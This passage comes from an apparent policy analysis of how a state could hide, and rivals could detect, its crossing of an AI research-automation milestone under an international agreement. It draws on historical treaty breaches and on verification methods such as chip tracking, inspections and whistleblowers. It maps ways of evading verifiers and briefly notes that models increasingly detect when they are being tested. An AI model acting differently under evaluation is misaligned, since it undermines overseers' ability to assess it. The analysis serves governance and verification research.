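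In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas were more open to the possibility that the deception campaign had an effect. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the book found that the campaign may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. The Bangor Daily News quotes it as saying that the deception may have led to the "massive expansion" of the anthrax programme in particular. These positions are compatible if the false reports affected how much anthrax the Soviets made but not whether they cheated. The reports could have played a larger role, because they were arriving while the leadership was deciding, but the timing is far from enough to show that they mattered.

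The weapons may also have looked like good value. In July 1989 the head of Biopreparat, Yuri Kalinin, told a Politburo commission that biological weapons were a poor man's atom bomb. By his figures, nuclear weapons cost 800 times as much and conventional weapons 2,000 times as much. Zilinskas suggests that planners might have wanted to infect Americans who had survived a nuclear war, or to offset China's advantage in numbers. However, Leitenberg says the delivery systems the Soviets built could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, which suggests the targets were in Europe and China. A former Biopreparat institute director told The Spectator (1993) about another possible use, in which special forces or terrorists would release plague in a city and deny it.

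Finally, some of the pressure came from scientists who wanted money. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's, largely because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted to catch up. He supposedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas admits the quotation may be apocryphal, but nearly all the scientists the two historians interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the most influential advocate of the new programme.

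This last explanation accounts for the timing. In the late 1960s the old programme was stagnating, and one of its scientists later claimed that the military had considered closing it. Its military value and Soviet distrust of the Americans had not prevented this neglect. Ovchinnikov's campaign added genetic engineering to the case for the programme, along with a fear that the Americans would develop it first. The generals still had to agree, and Zilinskas gives much of the credit for their agreement to Yefim Smirnov, the general who ran the existing programme.

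An AI company that wanted chips and state money would have a similar reason to tell its government that a rival country had secretly reached the milestone. Officials who could not check the claim might believe it.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The Soviet leadership planned to break the treaty before signing it. A, by contrast, might join a triggered agreement in good faith and be tempted to cheat only years later, when its leading company reached the milestone, possibly under a different government. The Soviet case is therefore poor evidence about how often a sincere signatory would change its mind, but better evidence about what a government can do once it has decided to lie.

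The Biological Weapons Convention banned these weapons outright, so the Soviet Union was hiding a continuing programme rather than an event that it would have to report. It had to hide factories, test animals, stocks of germs and an island in the Aral Sea. Secretly reaching an AI automation milestone at a declared site would leave much less to find. A data centre could not have an accident like the filter failure that killed people downwind of a Soviet plant, although an AI system might cause some other accident that drew attention to it.

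In other respects, A would be in a harder position than the Soviet Union was. The convention gave other countries no right to carry out inspections, and for years Western governments did not suspect a programme on this scale. Rival governments are already watching the leading AI companies, and a triggered agreement could include monitoring from the day of signature. The Soviet programme never faced these conditions, so it cannot show how well A could keep a secret under them.

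A's secret would also need to last for much less time than the Soviet one. The Soviet programme needed many years to develop its weapons, and the Soviet Union never used them in a war. If automated research can produce a decisive lead within months, A could succeed by keeping its secret for a small fraction of the time between the convention's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection.

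## What other hidden breaches show

The Soviet Union was an unusually closed country, so its biological programme may be a poor guide to how long other states can keep a breach secret. States have also secretly broken agreements about missiles, whaling and budget deficits, and one of those states, Greece, was a democracy with a free press. The useful facts about each case are whether the state could have left the agreement openly, why it stayed, how long the secret lasted and what ended it.

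### Counting secret nuclear programmes

In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, Narang (2016) describes four ways that states pursue nuclear weapons. Sprinters, such as the United States and China, built them as fast as they could because nobody could stop them. States in sheltered pursuit, such as Israel and Pakistan, had a powerful ally that tolerated the work. Hedgers assembled the technology but put off deciding whether to build a weapon. Hiders worked in secret because other countries could have stopped them and no great power would protect them.

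At least 29 states have made some effort towards nuclear weapons, 19 have tried to build them and 10 have succeeded, according to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, an article about Narang's 2022 book. Six of the ten raced to build them, and three had the protection of a more powerful state. South Africa is the only one that succeeded by hiding its programme. It built its weapons in the 1980s, dismantled them, and disclosed them in 1993. Libya, Iraq and Syria also hid their programmes, but other countries caught them before they succeeded. Israeli jets bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, when by Narang's account it was within weeks of completion.

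It is tempting to read these numbers as a failure rate for hiding, but there are several problems with that.

The count leaves out every programme that nobody ever found. It includes South Africa because the country confessed. The United States had suspected something, and Pik Botha, a senior South African politician, had told American leaders in 1981 about his country's expanding nuclear "capacities", but the US government had little concrete information. If South Africa had dismantled its bombs and said nothing, historians might still be arguing about whether they existed. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, cites research finding that most countries that independently developed gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, did so undetected.

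A hidden weapons programme can also fail for reasons that have little to do with detection. In 1983 the CIA could identify no nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. Over the following years Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely without other countries noticing. Miller thinks Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War of 1990–91, fought mainly over Kuwait, ended the programme. Iraq counts as a hider that failed, but if it had not invaded Kuwait it might have built a weapon in secret, as South Africa did.

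Detection can also come too late. North Korea, which Narang places in the sheltered group, began building a reactor in 1980. The United States spotted the construction in 1982, realised in 1984 that the reactor was well suited to making plutonium, and became convinced in 1989 that the aim was weapons. By the time the United States organised international action in 1992, North Korea had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

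South Africa, the only one of these states that succeeded in hiding its weapons program, did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) until 1991. Its bombs therefore did not violate the NPT, and inspectors had no general right to look for them. Iraq, Libya and Syria had all joined. South Africa is a weak precedent for A because it had no such treaty to evade.

Finally, Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, a generally admiring review of the book, points out that Narang studied only states that had at least considered the bomb. The theory does not cover most countries, which signed the NPT and kept to it, so the count cannot show how often a party to an agreement decides to cheat.

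Narang's work is more useful on motives. Hiders hope to present their weapons as a fait accompli, avoiding pressure from other countries during development. A would want almost the same thing from the lead window. Narang also observes that leaders often expect to lose the programme if caught, but not to lose power. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, lost the reactor in 2007 and stayed in office for years. If A's leaders think the same way, the threat of exposure will do little to deter them.

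### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Russia inherited the Soviet obligations. It could have lawfully withdrawn on six months' notice under Article XV, and it had made its dislike of the treaty known. A US compliance report quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* refers to a history of Russian "anti-INF" overtures before the missile tests.

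The United States says Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. The fullest public account is *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, from November 2018. The INF Treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each kind of test could pass as lawful, but together they gave Russia a missile that flew to a banned range and could be launched from a vehicle. Russia was also testing permitted missiles at the same site, and Coats thought it was counting on those tests as cover.

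A could do something similar with a milestone defined by the share of research that AI performs. It might let AI run nearly all the experiments in one project and nearly all the planning in another, and report that neither project had automated research. An inspector who saw only one project would find nothing wrong.

Coats said Russia stayed in the treaty to keep the United States constrained while Russia quietly built and deployed the missile. This fits the payoff model, but it is the opinion of Russia's main rival, and no Russian document on the decision is public. Russia denies the charge and says the missile's longest flight covered less than 480 kilometres. Washington has not published the flight data that would settle the matter.

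The missile did not stay secret for long. American officials had noticed suspicious activity by 2008, probably soon after testing began, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). But they started telling members of Congress only in late 2011, raised the matter with Russia in 2013, and accused it publicly in July 2014. Russia completed its flight tests by 2015 and apparently deployed the missile in December 2016. It refused to admit that the missile existed until after Washington published the missile's designation in late 2017, and then claimed that the range was legal.

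The United States announced research on a ground-launched missile in December 2017 and left the treaty on 2 August 2019, about eleven years after the first suspicions. Even if Russia's secret lasted only two or three years, Russia benefited from most of a decade of American compliance. How much Russia gained is debatable, since the US defence secretary, James Mattis, said in 2017 that the violation gave it no significant military advantage.

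In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile. American officials refused, saying that looking at a missile does not show how far it can fly. Inspectors at one of A's data centres would have a similar problem, because they could not tell from looking at a rack of chips who planned the experiments running on it.

### Iraq's biological weapons

Iraq is the case in which inspectors had the most power. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after losing the Gulf War. That year, the UN Security Council required Iraq, as part of the ceasefire terms, to declare and give up any biological weapons, and set up an inspection body, UNSCOM, to check. These terms had no withdrawal clause. Iraq could have refused openly, but it was already under sanctions, and the countries that would have responded had just defeated it.

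Iraq denied having biological weapons. Smithson dates the restart of its programme to 1983. In 1987 the research moved to Salman Pak, where it expanded under the guise of agricultural research. The trade ministry bought 39 tons of growth media, the nutrients used to culture bacteria, supposedly for the health ministry. It also bought machines for filling containers, supposedly for a biological pesticide. In 1990 the head of Iraq's military industries, Hussein Kamal, ordered a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant to switch to making botulinum toxin. Because the plant already existed and had an innocent purpose, Iraq could start a banned activity there without building anything that would show up in satellite images.

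The inspectors pressed Iraq to account for the thirty-nine tons of growth medium, which was far more than hospitals need. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents but still denied putting them into weapons. On 7 August Kamal, who was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and probably the second most powerful man in the country, defected to Jordan with some of the secrets. Iraq then admitted that it had made weapons too.

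The programme had stayed hidden for about twelve years, and inspectors were in the country for the last four. Smithson takes the case as proof that biological inspections can work, contrary to the conventional view, and that seems right. But UNSCOM needed those four years even with the Security Council's authority over a defeated state, a power no government would voluntarily grant a rival. Inspectors would have a hard task under an AI agreement that gave them weaker rights and a lead window of one year.

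Iraq's record of lying also made its later denials hard to believe, including the true ones before the invasion of 2003.

### Soviet whaling

The closest parallels to hiding that the milestone has been reached are Soviet whaling and Greek budget figures, because both breaches were largely false reporting. Other countries knew about the Soviet whaling ships and the Greek treasury, just as B would know about A's laboratories, but they didn't have the true numbers.

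Fifteen countries signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in December 1946, and it took effect in November 1948. Members of the International Whaling Commission, which runs the convention, had to respect catch limits, leave certain species alone, and report the number, species, sex, length and location of the whales they killed. The Soviet Union began falsifying its reports in 1948. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014), estimate that Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales and left about 179,000 of them out of the reports. In the Antarctic they killed 48,721 humpbacks and reported 2,710. They killed 3,368 southern right whales, a protected species, and reported four.

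A member could lawfully exempt itself from any new decision by objecting within 90 days, and the Soviet Union often did. Members could also leave the convention, as Norway and the Netherlands did for a few years around 1960 during an argument over national quotas.

Soviet delegates kept voting for strict whaling limits. At meetings in Norway in 1960, Norwegian whalers concluded that the Soviet Union was ignoring the limits and stayed in the convention because it valued "imposing restrictions on their competitors". Coats attributed the same motive to Russia nearly sixty years later.

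Ivashchenko and Clapham put more weight on the Soviet economy. Planners set production targets without considering how many whales were left, and crews who met them earned bonuses of 25 to 60 percent of their salaries. The government put its own inspectors on the ships to enforce the whaling rules. In 1966, inspectors on one fleet recorded that 4,391 of its 6,006 kills broke the rules, and that the fleet still missed its target. When inspectors on the same fleet tried to stop the killing of undersized sperm whales in 1968, Moscow told them to help fulfil the plan. The breach could therefore happen without a grand strategy, because a ministry had a target it could not meet honestly. Something similar could easily happen between A's government and a company that had promised it rapid progress.

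Outsiders had plenty of clues that Soviet catch reports were false. The Soviet Union was running four Antarctic fleets in 1961–62, although two could have caught its whole quota. Three scientists assessing whale numbers for the IWC found that every other country was catching fewer whales for the same effort, while the Soviet figures were, in the words of one of the scientists, Sidney Holt, "all over the place". A Soviet captain advised Holt not to waste too much time on them. The Soviets also returned marker tags that scientists had fired into two humpbacks, but reported finding them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. Then humpback numbers off eastern Australia and New Zealand collapsed, and the whaling stations on shore had to close.

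Nobody formally accused the Soviet Union at the IWC. Norway feared that the Soviets would walk out, and the convention had no procedure for reporting another member's violations. The precedent is discouraging for B, which may well keep quiet too if its evidence is only suggestive and it thinks an accusation would destroy the agreement.

International observers eventually ended most of the cheating. Norway proposed them in 1954, but the Soviet delegation stalled for years. It refused to discuss the idea while some whaling countries were outside the convention, then wanted new quotas first, and at one point said that observers on its ships should come only from communist countries. An internal Soviet report from 1961 explains the reluctance. According to the report, 60 percent of the Antarctic fleets' catch violated the rules, and international inspection would put an end to all of those catches.

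The large illegal catches stopped when observers came aboard in 1972, though some falsification continued for a few more years. The Soviet Union and Japan placed observers on each other's ships. At least some of the Japanese observers knew about illegal catches at a time when Japan was buying Soviet whale meat, and Japanese whalers were also falsifying figures.

The public learned the truth only in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The whaling industry had kept accurate figures in secret internal reports, and researchers have used them to correct the record. A would probably also keep accurate figures, because its officials would want to know how far the automation had gone.

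Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell found that the Soviet Union reported false figures for 8 of the 12 whale species hunted in the North Pacific, and that it exaggerated some catches to camouflage illegal ones. It reported killing 11,363 sei whales there but had killed 7,698. Under an AI treaty, A could likewise add a few errors that don't favour it, so that B would miss the cheating if it only checked whether A's errors always favour A.

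The false data also misled other policymakers. Soviet fleets killed large numbers of small female sperm whales and reported them as males. The IWC concluded that whalers were taking too many males, and lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift the hunting towards females, which Soviet whalers had already depleted. Similarly, B might plan its own safety rules and research around a level of automation that A had passed a year earlier.

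### Greek deficits and the 3 percent limit

The European Union's (EU's) deficit limit works much like a trigger. When a government's deficit exceeds 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the European Commission can open an excessive deficit procedure, which brings closer oversight of the country's budget. Governments report their own deficit figures twice a year, and the EU's statistics office, Eurostat, checks the figures but has no power to audit the governments.

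In 2004 Greece's figures fell apart. The table uses the numbers that Eurostat (2004) published after going back over seven years of Greek accounts.

| Year | Deficit as first given, % of GDP | Deficit as revised in 2004, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| 1998 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 2000 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 2001 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2002 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2003 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

In six of the seven years, the original deficit figure was below the 3 percent limit and the revised one was above it. Greece had joined the euro in 2001, and a deficit above the limit should have kept it out.

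In March 2004, Greece first reported a deficit of 1.7 percent for 2003. Later that month it sent revised data, which the Commission used to forecast a deficit of 2.95 percent. After Eurostat questioned the Greek authorities in April, they submitted a figure of 3.2 percent on 4 May, which was above the trigger, and the Commission opened the excessive deficit procedure on 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to SEC(2004)815* (2004). By the autumn it was clear that Greece had been in excessive deficit since at least 2000, according to EU Monitor. Oversight had started years late because Greece itself supplied the figures that would trigger it.

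Greece did this without having to hide any buildings. The biggest corrections for 2000 to 2003 came from military equipment that Greece had left out and from a social security surplus that it had overstated. Some of the mistakes may have been honest, since accountants can disagree about whether to record a weapon when the state pays for it or when it arrives, and Greek record-keeping was poor. B would face much the same mixture of real confusion and convenient error in an argument about how to count automated research.

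The treaties gave Greece no lawful way to leave the euro once it had joined, but in the late 1990s it could have reported its real deficits and joined later. It presumably did not want to wait. Greece also faced little penalty when it was caught. In November 2004 its finance minister admitted that the deficit had not been below 3 percent in any year since 1999, and Commission officials said that the country's membership was not in question, according to DW's *Greece Admits Breaking Rules* (2004).

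The EU then watched Greece more closely than any other member. Between 2004 and 2009 Eurostat made ten visits and expressed formal doubts about the Greek data five times. The Commission had asked for stronger powers to check national figures, but the member states granted only some of them. In October 2009 Greece raised its deficit for 2008 from 5.0 to 7.7 percent, and its forecast for 2009 from 3.7 to 12.5 percent. By the following April the 2009 figure had reached 13.6 percent (MNI, 2010). Some of the increase in the 2009 forecast came from the economic crisis and election-year overspending, not from correcting false data. But the European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) described deliberate misreporting by the Greek authorities in 2009, and conceded that the regulation had been written on the assumption that governments would cooperate in good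 faith, without fraud in mind.

Greece's misreporting before 2004 is the better parallel to hiding an AI milestone, because it hid that Greece had exceeded the deficit limit. The 5.0 percent deficit reported in 2009 was already above the limit, so that misreporting hid only the size of the problem.

Both times, the truth came out soon after Greece changed governments. The government that took office in spring 2004 ordered an audit, and an EU official told MNI that the one elected in October 2009 had "to clarify a lot of things". Eurostat's persistent questions helped, especially in 2004. But a new government can blame bad numbers on its predecessor, which makes honesty much easier. If A is a democracy, an election could expose a hidden crossing in the same way, but only if it falls within the lead window.

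Honest reporting then became risky for officials. Critics in Greece suspected the statistics office of inflating the 2009 deficit to justify austerity, and court cases began against three of its officials in January 2013. The Commission confirmed the next day that the figures were accurate, according to Agence Europe's *Commission attests to accuracy of Greek deficit figures* (2013). An official in A who certified that the milestone had been reached, and so brought in foreign inspectors, could expect similar treatment.

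### Hiding first and declaring later

Some states plan to hide a breach only until they can safely reveal it. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned Germany from having an air force. Germany secretly evaded these limits through the 1920s and early 1930s, partly by training pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and was bringing back conscription. Britain and France protested but did not use force.

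In this pattern, a state hides its breach while it is weak and withdraws openly once other states can no longer easily punish it. A might do the same, and might even proudly announce at the end of the lead window that it has crossed the milestone.

### How long secrecy lasted

| Case | Lawful way out | Likely reason for not using it | Time until exposure | What ended the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
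| Soviet biological weapons | Three months' notice | To seem compliant and keep the element of surprise | 14½ years after the treaty took effect | A defector |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | Six months' notice | To keep the United States bound | Close to a decade until the public accusation | US intelligence |
| Iraq's biological weapons | None from the 1991 terms | Fear of sanctions and force | About 12 years, four of them under inspection | Inspectors, then a defector |
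| Soviet whaling | Objection or withdrawal | To keep competitors bound and meet production targets | 46 years, though most of the cheating stopped after 24 | The Soviet collapse |
| Greek deficits | None from the euro, but Greece could have joined later | To join the euro sooner | Six to seven years for the oldest figures | New governments and Eurostat |

These cases suggest that a government can keep a breach from being publicly established for years, even when its partners are suspicious and, in Iraq's case, even with inspectors in the country.

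Suspicion came much sooner than proof. American officials had doubts about the missile six years before they accused Russia, and whalers were complaining about Soviet cheating in the early 1950s. How B responds to a suspicion may therefore matter more than how quickly it gets proof. The IWC's observers went aboard every country's ships without anyone having to prove an accusation first, and this ended most of the illegal whaling 22 years before anyone published the evidence.

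These cases can't provide a reliable detection rate. The table could include only breaches that came to light, so the rate among its five cases is necessarily 100 percent. The rate also depends on the lead window. With a one-year window, it drops to zero, or to one in six if Greece's false figure for 2008, which lasted about six months, counts as a separate breach. The sample may also understate how often breaches are detected quickly, because historians write books about secrets that lasted for decades and tend to ignore those exposed within a month.

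The evidence would also be different. Soviet whalers depleted whale populations, Iraq had to import tons of growth media, and Russia had to fly its missile where others could track it. Reaching the AI milestone at a declared site might leave no comparable evidence, but the people who knew about it might be much freer to talk. None of the historical cases combines these conditions, so they can't show which would matter more.

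## How outsiders could discover a hidden crossing

If B suspects that A has hidden a crossing, B may have to find an undeclared site full of chips, or it may have to notice that AI has taken over work that people used to do at a declared site.

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on tracking chips, which helps much more with finding facilities than with noticing a change inside them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sorts checks on exported chips by whether they establish where the chips are, who is using them, or whether the use is prohibited. A company that reached the milestone at a declared site would pass all of these checks, because its chips would be where they should be, it would be a legitimate owner, and its research would not yet be prohibited.

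### Finding an undeclared site

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips or their key components, so outsiders can estimate how many chips exist and look for any that are missing. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) do this with data from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and the others belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

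The limit is loose, since a million chips could fill ten sites of 100,000 each. B could also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15 percent of the chips, although it was never meant to include small sites.

Outsiders can detect large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates for sites that nobody has tried to hide.

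| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Cooling visible from above | Can satellites pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Very large cooling plant | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers, unusual on such a small building | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those at a hospital or supermarket | Rarely |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No |

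The dividing line at 10 megawatts is based on a single open-source project, whose software recognised every data centre above that size in a small sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but a state would presumably try to hide a secret site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that in that case nobody can rule out sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. They consider a site of 100,000 difficult but not impossible to hide.

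The power figure for the largest site is probably a little low. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the computing equipment alone at one Google data centre in Nebraska, equivalent to 199,000 H100s, draws 237 megawatts, or about 119 megawatts per 100,000. With cooling, about 130 megawatts is a reasonable estimate for a site of 100,000 H100s. An electricity company would almost certainly notice that much demand, but it might not know what the power was for, since some American cryptocurrency mines draw up to 500 megawatts.

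Chips are also becoming more efficient. Epoch AI projects that the Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts by late 2028, or about 44 megawatts per 100,000. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000, so satellites would miss more computing power.

A might be able to do useful research at a site too small to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic advances behind two language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett found that researchers had developed about half of those advances with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Even the strict ban drafted by Scher and colleagues would leave such clusters unmonitored.

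Even so, A might not be able to do half of frontier AI research at a small secret site. Developers report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, and some of the most important advances show their full benefit only at large scale. A small site might produce promising ideas, but A would need a much larger cluster to test them properly and build a better model. Scher suggests having inspectors review training on monitored clusters for undeclared methods. This could expose secret research if A used the results on a monitored cluster.

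### Noticing automated research at a declared site

After finding a data centre, B still has to work out what is happening inside. Epoch AI acknowledges on its website that even after a perfect analysis of a site, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it" (quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*). Finding out whether a person or an AI designed the experiments is harder still.

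Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly optimistic about known sites, because inspectors with continuous access could monitor the chips and, as a last resort, cut the power. Under a basic triggered agreement, B can do neither before A declares the crossing.

Scher's catalogue contains 28 mechanisms, of which 8 mainly concern covert projects, 12 concern declared organisations, 5 check how known chips are used, and 3 are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher wrote it with a ban on certain research in mind, so any account of what these mechanisms could reveal about a crossing is mostly inference. No government has used any of them to check how far a rival has automated its research.

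The most ambitious ones monitor the computing itself. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance by itself:

- Security features built into the chips could keep a record of what they run.
- Network taps could intercept the data that chips send each other.
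- Sensors could measure power use, to check that the work a company declares accounts for all the computing it does.
- Whistleblower programmes could encourage staff to report violations.
- Interviews could expose inconsistencies in what staff say.
- National intelligence agencies could gather evidence without the other side's cooperation.

The layers are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Those involving chips, taps and sensors still need substantial research, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until that research is done.

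Even if the equipment worked, B would have to know what to look for. Power measurements may help to distinguish training a model from running one, but Baker and colleagues consider them too coarse to identify particular kinds of development. An experiment draws the same power whether a person or an AI designed it. The amount of computing a company uses to run models for its own use might be more revealing, because AI systems that do research need chips to run on. If a third of the chips were running models that no customer was using, B could reasonably ask what those models were doing. A might have an innocent answer, such as that they were generating training data.

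The content of the work would be much better evidence. Scher proposes that AI systems review a company's code, experiment logs and model outputs, and show inspectors only the findings that matter for the agreement. To detect a crossing, the review could check which experiments an AI proposed and how often a person changed the plan. Developers already use automated classifiers to catch misuse of their models, so extending them to detect AI research would be fairly easy. It would be much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the classifiers were applied to everything and were not fooled.

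Resident auditors could notice things that logs don't record. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests something similar for AI companies. An auditor who spent a year in A's leading laboratory would probably notice if the researchers had stopped choosing experiments and were mostly reading the agents' reports. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators continuing access of roughly this kind, but it is much easier for a company to invite evaluators than for a state worried about spies to admit a rival's inspectors.

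Interviews are easier to arrange. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff. B's inspectors could ask researchers to describe their last few experiments, including who suggested them and who checked the results. A group that had agreed to lie would have to keep its story consistent, which gets harder as the group grows. But nobody knows how often interviews would expose a well-prepared group, and lie detectors would add little. The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) require polygraph tests for their staff, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

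B could also test A's models for unexplained gains in ability. Almost any large improvement would be suspicious under a standing ban, but a triggered agreement allows A to improve its models until the crossing, so B would have to show that they had improved faster than A's chips and staff could explain. Scher warns that researchers have no strong basis for predicting what a given amount of computing and research will produce, and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. A surprising result could justify further investigation but would not prove a crossing, and B could not test a model that A kept entirely to itself.

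Changes in hiring and publication are weaker clues, but B can look for them without A's permission. Scher briefly mentions hiring as something financial intelligence might detect. A company that kept producing more research while it stopped recruiting researchers might have automated their work, or it might have run short of money. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, routinely analyses scientific literature for signs of undeclared activity. A halt in publication can also be a sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so B could infer less from a similar silence.

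B could combine several of these signs. If internal use of AI rose, recruitment stopped and the models improved unusually quickly, each change might have its own innocent explanation, but all of those explanations would have to be true at once. The combination might be enough to justify an inspection, though it wouldn't settle the argument about where the milestone lies.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how soon verification could be ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues are more guarded about what the US and China could do together. They discuss mechanisms based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which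 they say vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

Shih and colleagues also examine how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. In the case of automation, an inspector could check "a named person approved every training run above a certain size" much more easily than "AI does most of the research." However, a company could meet that approval condition even if the person approved everything without reading it.

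States also do not always use their legal rights. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

### Whistleblowers and defectors

Scher puts whistleblowers first among the methods for finding covert AI projects, and thinks that they and intelligence agencies would probably be the most effective. Neither requires new technology, and people can report things that sensors would miss, such as what a minister knew. A defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and another helped to end Iraq's.

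Large AI projects have had many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3, and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies' lists probably leave out many others who would notice a violation, such as data-centre staff.

A hidden crossing has fewer kinds of witness than a secret data centre. Baker and colleagues list the people who might know about an undeclared data centre, including builders, maintenance crews, suppliers of chips and electricity, and finance and procurement staff. If A reaches the milestone at a declared site, most of these people have nothing unusual to report, because everyone already knows about the data centre. The witnesses are mainly the researchers, the people who allocate computing time, and the officials who decided to say nothing.

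Many of those witnesses might not realise they know anything important. A researcher may see that agents run most of one team's experiments without knowing what happens elsewhere or what A has told B. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees check the parts of their employer's declarations that concern their own work. If A reports that people still design most experiments, a researcher on a team where this is plainly false could say so without knowing about the wider deception.

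Employees would also need a safe way to talk. Encrypted messages are little help if the state controls an employee's computer or watches their home. Baker and colleagues propose that the country being inspected regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building secured by the other country's inspectors. Everyone would stay for the same length of time so that a whistleblower would not stand out. The two countries would agree on the questions beforehand, to keep inspectors from using the visits as a general search for trade secrets.

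Whistleblower protections could also help A if it were telling the truth. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes them as a way for employees to credibly confirm their employers' claims. If hundreds of employees could safely contradict A's report and none did, B would have some reason to believe it.

Money and protection might persuade more people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher proposes offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Rewards could also encourage false alarms, so Baker and colleagues would pay only for independently confirmed allegations. They are unsure whether any of this would work against a state that tried hard to limit the secret to a few loyal people.

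Scher also suggests requiring five or more employees from different divisions to sign regular statements that their company is complying. A could still lie, but would have to either deceive each signer or let them in on the secret, and each additional person who knows might reveal it.

### A model of how secrets leak

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to calculate how quickly secrets come out, to show that scientists could not have faked the Moon landings or suppressed a cure for cancer without somebody talking. The same mathematics applies to a government hiding a crossing.

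Suppose N people know a secret and each has a probability p of revealing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that everyone stays quiet for the year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of a leak is

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treats φ as the average number of leaks per year. If the number of people stays constant, the chance that the secret is out after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

The original paper used this formula even when the number of people changed, multiplying the whole elapsed time by the current value of φ. This produced the odd result that a secret could become less likely to have leaked as the people who knew it died. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed this by adding up the risk over the whole period:

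L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(s) ds), with the integral running from 0 to t

The results for a constant number of people stay the same. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the corrected form.

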